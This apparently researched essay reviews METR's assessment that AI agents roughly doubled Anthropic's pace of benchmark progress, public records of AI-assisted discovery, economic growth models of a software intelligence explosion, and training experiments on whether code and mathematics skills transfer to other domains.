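| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
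| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The first row means that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The confidence interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The data alone therefore cannot show whether the pace of progress rose slightly or nearly tripled.

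METR gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores indicated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed on a speed-up of about two times. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed. He also writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

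### A faster trend or a single jump

A company's progress can double for one year without its long-term rate doubling. Suppose its models used to gain 15 points a year and gained 30 this year. If the long-term rate has doubled, they will gain another 30 next year. If the rate stayed the same and one unusually good model added the extra 15 points, they will gain only 15.

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. METR could also see scores for unreleased models, and it dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The newer ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. With the latest internal models, the estimate rose to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier document that Anthropic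 published alongside one of its Haiku models.

A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. When dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research raised this to 1.69. This fit is no better supported than METR's, since it leaves out the Sonnet models and has few data points. But it shows that part of the estimated doubling could be a one-time gain, with most of the acceleration remaining. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

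### A slow start and saturated benchmarks

METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist builds on this to offer a different explanation, that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 happened mostly at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. On this view, each company sped up once, when large-scale RL for reasoning began to produce gains, and Anthropic did so later.

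This is a serious objection because OpenAI's slope apparently stayed high after its acceleration, so a new training method can double the rate of progress for a long time without agents doing any of the research. The objection could also help explain the estimate of 1.4, since OpenAI's fast growth would be part of the earlier period once other developers' models are included. The main difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so the objection holds only if Anthropic's RL had little effect on the trend for more than half a year.

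Saturation makes the newest scores less certain. Under the formula for the index, a rise from 98% to 99% represents about 18 times as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. When models score close to 100%, a few lucky answers or mistakes in the answer key can therefore change the estimate a lot. METR notes that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, so the true acceleration could be higher or lower than 1.9. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that almost no model can do.

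METR's conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that there may be no similar acceleration on messier tasks. Data from OpenAI give this caution some support. According to Naam, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. These data come from a different company and cover a short period, but a twofold acceleration on benchmarks need not mean the same acceleration in useful work.

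The true acceleration could also be higher than METR's estimate. Training takes time, so the newest models partly reflect research that people did with older, weaker agents. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take three to six months to show up in a model's scores. If so, the measured rate of progress lags behind the current rate. METR also lists the possibility that AI systems are closer to automating AI research than they appear.

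### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If models now improve at twice the earlier rate, an 80% share means that they would improve at about 1.2 times the earlier rate had AI's contribution not grown. If they now improve at only 1.3 times the earlier rate, the same share means that AI's added contribution equals about a quarter of the earlier rate.

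The guess concerns October 2026. METR believes factors other than AI probably played a large part in the initial speedup in progress in late 2025, which is close to nostalgebraist's position. The two disagree mainly about what has kept the rate high since then.

METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. The remaining gains must then come largely from better algorithms and data, but several things could have improved those, including more researchers, more experiment compute, a new method or help from AI. Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period, so its staff would have to grow faster than before, or become much better, to explain a steeper slope. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom named it as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did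 not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

The interviews do show how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress might require a labour uplift of about ten, so the polls are at least compatible with METR's conclusion. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's own 2025 trial showed.

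The data can show that Anthropic's progress sped up while its staff came to rely heavily on agents, and that one obvious alternative explanation does not fit. This evidence cannot establish cause the way a randomised trial can, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without its agents. Comparing companies gives a further check, since if agents caused the acceleration, other companies with similar agents should show something like it.

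*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), another series of LessWrong posts, uses OpenAI's November figures to argue that they do not. OpenAI researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This counts somewhat against METR's conclusion, since running more experiments is one of the main ways agents could speed up progress. However, a shortage of compute could keep the number of experiments flat while agents make each one more useful. Comparing the two companies' rates of improvement, including unreleased models, would be a stronger test, but OpenAI has not allowed an equivalent assessment.

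METR also found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So far, the acceleration seems to come from people working with AI. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

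### What readers cannot check

Most of METR's key evidence is not public. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show whether researchers are finding compute multipliers faster, without relying on saturated benchmarks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

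METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

An earlier disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows why outside access still matters. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher factor plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section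 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Discoveries that anyone can count

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) uses public records, which avoid the problem of redaction, to look for changes in the rate at which people and AI systems find software vulnerabilities, solve mathematical problems and improve algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The study treats January 2026 as a likely time for AI's effects to become visible.

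Discovery of vulnerabilities sped up sharply. The table shows the number disclosed in four widely used pieces of software or groups of products.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

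Even here, it is hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's showed any sign of AI use. Some finders may not have mentioned using AI, or companies may have spent more on ordinary security work because they feared AI-assisted attacks. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the total number disclosed grew by 45%. Attacks can come months after disclosure, so this gap may shrink.

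The study found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, though this is harder to measure. New combinatorics papers on one preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, which shows more activity but not necessarily more important results. By August, when these figures end, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known older lists. AI systems have solved many more problems since then.

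The study examined seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model in a public competition called the nanoGPT speedrun. None showed a clear acceleration, which seems to conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic. AI systems made five contributions to the nanoGPT record, but these made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. Another AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which is not unusual compared with earlier records.

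Public records are a weak guide to what happens inside an AI company. Stockfish has already had years of optimisation, and volunteers on such projects have far less money to spend on agents. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier AI development, so outsiders may get less help than its own researchers do. Companies can keep their best algorithms secret, and the gains they do announce are hard to combine into a measure of overall progress. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important kernel 23% faster, but this reduced the training time of its Gemini model by only 1%.

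## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved little training time because the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time. Even a kernel that ran instantly could not have saved more. Similarly, how much agents can speed up research as a whole is limited by the share of research time spent on the tasks they speed up. Economists have built on this idea to ask whether AI that speeds up AI research could keep speeding it up.

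### The bottleneck formula

If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose agents do 80% of a research team's work ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 20 days for the work that agents can't speed up and 8 for the rest, so the team works about 3.6 times as fast. If the agents were 100 times as fast instead of ten, the team would work 4.8 times as fast, and even faster agents couldn't raise that above 5. Using the original agents on 90% of the work would make the team 5.3 times as fast. Once agents are fast, a team gains more from using them on more kinds of work than from making them faster.

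The formula underestimates the speedup if researchers can rearrange their work. It holds only when a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work, but a team that can produce code with almost no effort might run ten small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The Cobb-Douglas function, which Thomas Kwa of METR used to estimate uplift at Anthropic, allows for such substitution.

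The formula also describes a single moment. If faster research produces better agents, both s and k rise and research speeds up again. Whether these rounds of improvement grow or shrink depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

### A growth model with AI researchers

Most models of this loop adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. A version for AI is:

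growth rate of A = θ × (L^α × K^(1 − α))^λ × A^(−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and θ is a constant.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. If α is 0.5, doubling the labour alone raises total research input by 41%.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice as much progress.
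- β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles, unless research input rises.

Ideas become harder to find because developers can use each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

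Now suppose AI does all the research labour. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher, so L grows in proportion to A. (The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had used this step in a model of 1985, according to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.) If experiment compute stays fixed, then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ) × A^(−β) = A^(αλ − β)

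Growth speeds up only if αλ exceeds β. For example, if α is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, αλ is 0.4. If β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%, so progress keeps accelerating. If β is 0.5, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. AI systems still do all the research and improve themselves, but progress slows unless the company adds chips.

Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and neither is a feedback loop. GovAI's *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that chip design already has a feedback loop, since better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next ones.

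The condition is harder to meet if people must still do some of the work. Whitfill, an economist at METR, noted in a forum comment that under Cobb-Douglas assumptions the condition is also multiplied by s, the share of research labour that AI can do, so that sαλ has to exceed β. If β is 0.3 in the example above, AI that can do 80% of the labour just meets the condition (0.32), while AI that can do 70% does not (0.28). If research requires a task that only people can do, that task will eventually limit the pace of the rest.

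### Working back from a doubled pace

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes it possible to run the model backwards. Cotra asked how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. From progress to algorithms: Effective compute grows through training compute and through compute multipliers. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing as before, so the multipliers have to supply all the extra growth. She estimates that they would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This range fits the assumption that multipliers used to supply between half and two thirds of the growth. (At half, one unit of growth from each source makes two, and getting to four takes three units from multipliers.) She then uses 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration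 and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. From algorithms to labour: Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so α is 0.5. Her arithmetic also implies that no effort goes to waste through duplication, so λ is 1. Multipliers then grow with the square root of labour, and AI has to speed up labour by 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9 times.
3. From the start of the acceleration to today: Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra assumes that human staff and compute grow at about their old rates, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she guesses, it has to be about 10.

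Cotra calls the final number very uncertain, and the choice of α alone can change it a lot. If multipliers have to grow 2.5 times as fast, the required uplift is about 39 with an α of 0.25 and about 5 with an α of 0.57, before ideas get any harder. Anthropic and Redwood Research gave similar numbers, about 40 and about 5 respectively, when they disagreed about how much uplift would double progress. They may not have reasoned this way, but a disagreement about how far labour can advance research without more compute would be enough to explain the gap.

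The third step is just as sensitive. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and multipliers now grow 2.5 times as fast. The required uplift then rises from about 6 to 10 in less than two months if doubling the research input doubles efficiency, or in about three and a half months if it quadruples efficiency. An uplift of 10 could therefore be too low for an acceleration that has already lasted several months.

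A tenfold uplift here means each researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. This is different from having ten times the staff, who would duplicate one another's work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

The calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't show that it did. But it does make the claim testable. If careful measurements found that Anthropic's researchers work only twice as fast with AI, then either AI did not double progress or labour matters far more than Cotra assumed.

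### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought ask whether software could keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips once AI has fully automated AI research. They call this scenario a software intelligence explosion.

Their argument depends on the returns to research, r. When cumulative research input doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. In the growth model, r is λ/β. If r is above 1 and compute doesn't hold research back, doubling the input more than doubles efficiency. This more than doubles the number of AI systems doing research, so the next doubling comes sooner.

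Several groups have estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research input grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) relied on computer chess. The table gives these estimates as Tadepalli compiled them.

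| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

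Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. If we take these estimates at face value, a software intelligence explosion is plausible but far from certain.

The estimates differ partly because nobody has a good measure of research input. For the language-model estimate of 1.89, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which owe much to computer vision research. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute as the input instead, they got an r of about 0.96, half as high. This measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate.

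Output is hard to measure too. Researchers know only roughly how fast algorithms have improved on average, and reasoning models may have changed that rate.

Even with better data, the model may not apply to an explosion at all. Jones designed it for economies where research input grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply that input many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model predicts instant, infinite progress from infinitely many researchers, although real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. The model also treats AI progress as growth in the number of AI researchers without accounting for their intelligence, yet even an unlimited number of GPT-2s would be of little use. It isn't clear whether including intelligence would raise or lower r.

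Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, or check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

### Can more labour make up for scarce compute?

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only if research can advance without more experiment compute. If compute also matters, α times r has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If spending reflects how useful each input is, α is about one third. Multiplying by α reduces their highest estimate from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others also fall below 1.

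Under Cobb-Douglas, more labour always speeds up research at least a little. The compute objection goes further, holding that labour and compute may be such poor substitutes that additional labour eventually achieves almost nothing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The lower it is, the harder it is for one input to replace the other, and Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. If σ is below 1 and both inputs have equal weight today, then even unlimited labour can speed up research by no more than:

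maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

The limit on the speed-up is about 30-fold if σ is 0.83, about 5-fold if σ is 0.7, and exactly 2-fold if σ is 0.5. Davidson calculated the 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* At that speed, a year of software progress would take less than two weeks. Poor substitution therefore rules out endless acceleration but could still allow a very large speed-up, depending on σ.

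Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what companies buy. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company should buy more compute per researcher, and the size of the change indicates how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and obtained two contradictory results:

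| How Whitfill and Wu counted compute | Estimate of σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | λ is greater than β |
| Number of experiments near the size of the leading models | −0.10, or effectively zero | β is negative |

A negative β would mean that ideas become easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If it were true, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI.

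The results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a company has 100 times as much compute but its leading model also takes 100 times as much to train, it can run no more experiments near the size of its leading model than before. Companies replaced labour with compute as it became cheaper, if compute is measured in chips. But if it is measured in large experiments, they kept paying for an input that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that labour could not replace it.

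The data are too poor to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, so the number of large experiments could not vary in their data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which implies that far more compute was available for experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed.

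Other evidence suggests that large experiments do matter. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study in which pretraining algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more training compute than a company had. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever more compute, and AI systems with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

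The compute available for AI experiments has grown by many more orders of magnitude since 2012 than the number of researchers has. If compute and researchers were very poor substitutes, most of the added compute should have become useless long ago for lack of people, yet companies still want more. This counts against the objection, though less so if only large experiments matter, because their number has grown much less. I find this argument more convincing against a cap of 2 than against a cap of 30.

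### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

In the growth model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that AI can take over one by one. AI then has to improve in both capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks.

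An explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the bottleneck formula. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks with no increase in total AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while research staff at leading companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. The efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

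In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

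The capability estimate looks too high. METR's time horizon roughly tripled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. By Tadepalli's method, about three quarters of the remaining human-only work should have been automated as a result. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic rated none of its AI research as fully autonomous. That rating describes what Claude does rather than what it could do, but the gap between the estimate and the rating is large. Tadepalli's model also leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so its results can't be used to rebut the compute objection.

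### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists took a different approach and tried to measure the loop as it is today, while people still do much of the work. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the strengths of three links multiply to more than 1:

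return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 15 points when effective compute grows tenfold, so the last link is 6.5 in their units. The middle link then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15% or more.

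Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume AI gave engineers no speed-up at that time, then use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high, because the staff may have overestimated their uplift and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, the same fourfold uplift comes to about 3% per point.

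The figure per point is also an average, and recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones. If the uplift rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points raised it by 19%. This is why Cunningham and colleagues stress that the loop seems to be strengthening.

The threshold itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining small models, to 10 times a year, for all stages of development. Using the estimate for pretraining the largest models, 2.5 times a year, raises the threshold from 15% to about 18%. Using 10 times lowers it to about 7%, which even the average of 9% would exceed. Research input may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents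 grew 100-fold in six months. In a July 2026 METR note on the work, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". I would not put much weight on which side of the threshold the result falls.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may accelerate progress only temporarily. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one it can't. If AI makes the first half 100 times as efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

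METR found signs of such limits in a single run in which an agent sped up the training of a small language model, the task in the nanoGPT speedrun. METR estimates that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people could keep finding improvements.

Revenue could strengthen the loop, because better models earn money that pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback can cause self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. It is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres, and local opposition has already stopped some in the United States, where at least 20 projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

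Their condition includes only the capabilities that help AI find better algorithms. AI's progress at this research could therefore accelerate while other economically valuable skills improve more slowly, for example because data on them are scarce. Whitfill and Cunningham review these possible limits, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

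### How big and how explosive

A self-sustaining acceleration could still be modest if it starts slowly or soon runs into physical limits. Davidson and Houlden modelled its size using four main quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and the losses from having many AI researchers work in parallel. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The three years include progress that would normally come from additional compute, so software improvements alone would have to match the usual progress from software and compute combined.

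In the standard growth model, any growth that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity at a definite date. Few if any users of such models believe this would literally happen. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity also depends on the choice of equation. If the growth rate of A rises in proportion to the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

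Ord's main point concerns generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce the next. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But training and testing a model take time. If every generation takes at least a month, the halving stops after the third, which takes six weeks, and growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

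Ord also notes that these models mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. They may therefore underestimate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. A minimum generation time of a month would still allow twelve generations a year, compared with two at the start of the example.

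## Training experiments on whether skills carry over to other domains

A company could automate AI research with systems that are excellent at it but still poor at legal work. Whether this happens depends partly on capability transfer. The best evidence about what causes transfer comes from experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. If two copies of a model differ only in their training, a reliable difference in their scores must come from the training. Most of these experiments train on code or mathematics, which are only parts of AI research.

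### Code in pretraining

Developers include code in pretraining data even for models not mainly meant for programming. Code made up 17% of the data for Meta's Llama 3, up from 4.5% for Llama 2. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested what code contributes by pretraining 64 small models on different mixtures of code and text.

In one experiment, training on code improved a model's performance on tasks that contain no code. One model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. The second model was trained on less than half as much text, yet it scored 8.8% higher (in relative terms) on tests of reasoning in natural language, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

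Factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose. When Aryabumi and colleagues mixed code and text from the start and kept the total amount of data fixed, a model with 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning than one without code, but 3.4% lower on knowledge. With 75% code, reasoning held up but knowledge fell by 31%. With only code, reasoning fell by 18% and knowledge by 86%. A model has to learn facts from text about them, and each token of code replaced a token of text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) similarly found that more code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, but could harm performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks.

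The largest models Aryabumi and colleagues trained had 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Leading models already have plenty of code in their pretraining data, so the more relevant question now is how further training on code and mathematics affects them.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models from other developers. Some models with high mathematics scores had also improved in other fields, while others had got worse. The training method predicted this difference better than model size. Models trained with RL mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often lost some of them.

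These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another using RL with a reward for reaching the right answer. The table shows the average score, in percent, on each group of four benchmarks.

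| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

A single planning benchmark accounts for much of the gain in other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7% on it, while both trained copies scored over 65%. Such a large jump after both kinds of training suggests that the model partly learned how to present an answer rather than how to plan. Excluding this benchmark, RL raised the average for other reasoning from 36.6% to 46.2%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5%. RL on mathematics also raised the coding score from 29.7% to 40.6%, whereas supervised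 fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%.

The same benchmark distorts the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

The reported index for RL and other reasoning is about 80%, but it falls to about 15% without the planning benchmark, where an increase from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of more than 500%. Transfer from mathematics was real in this experiment but much weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

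RL may preserve other abilities because it trains on the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's writing, including details irrelevant to solving the problem. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's word choices less than supervised fine-tuning did, and that the affected words were often logical connectives such as "but" and "so". This is probably not the full explanation, because on tasks that need little reasoning, RL shifted the model's internal representations almost as far as supervised fine-tuning did, even though the scores were 32 points apart.

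*SWE-RL* (2025) found the same contrast for code. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RL only on fixing software problems improved on five kinds of tasks outside its training. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning did worse on some of these tasks, although its training data also included general coding and dialogue.

But RL does not guarantee transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of RL on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 1.7 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 0.3. The gap widened further with more training, then levelled off.

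### Six domains compared

Those studies trained on one domain at a time, so they cannot show whether some domains are easier than others to improve by training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected verifiable tasks in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). They used RL to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters either on 3,000 examples from a single domain or on all 18,000 examples, then tested every model on every domain.

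Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on another domain, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless the training included examples from those domains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any reasoning task can bring out what models have already learned. The simulation result is the most surprising because the tasks consist of computer code, yet training a model to write programs did little to help it predict what programs do. Little skill can therefore carry over even between domains with the same subject matter.

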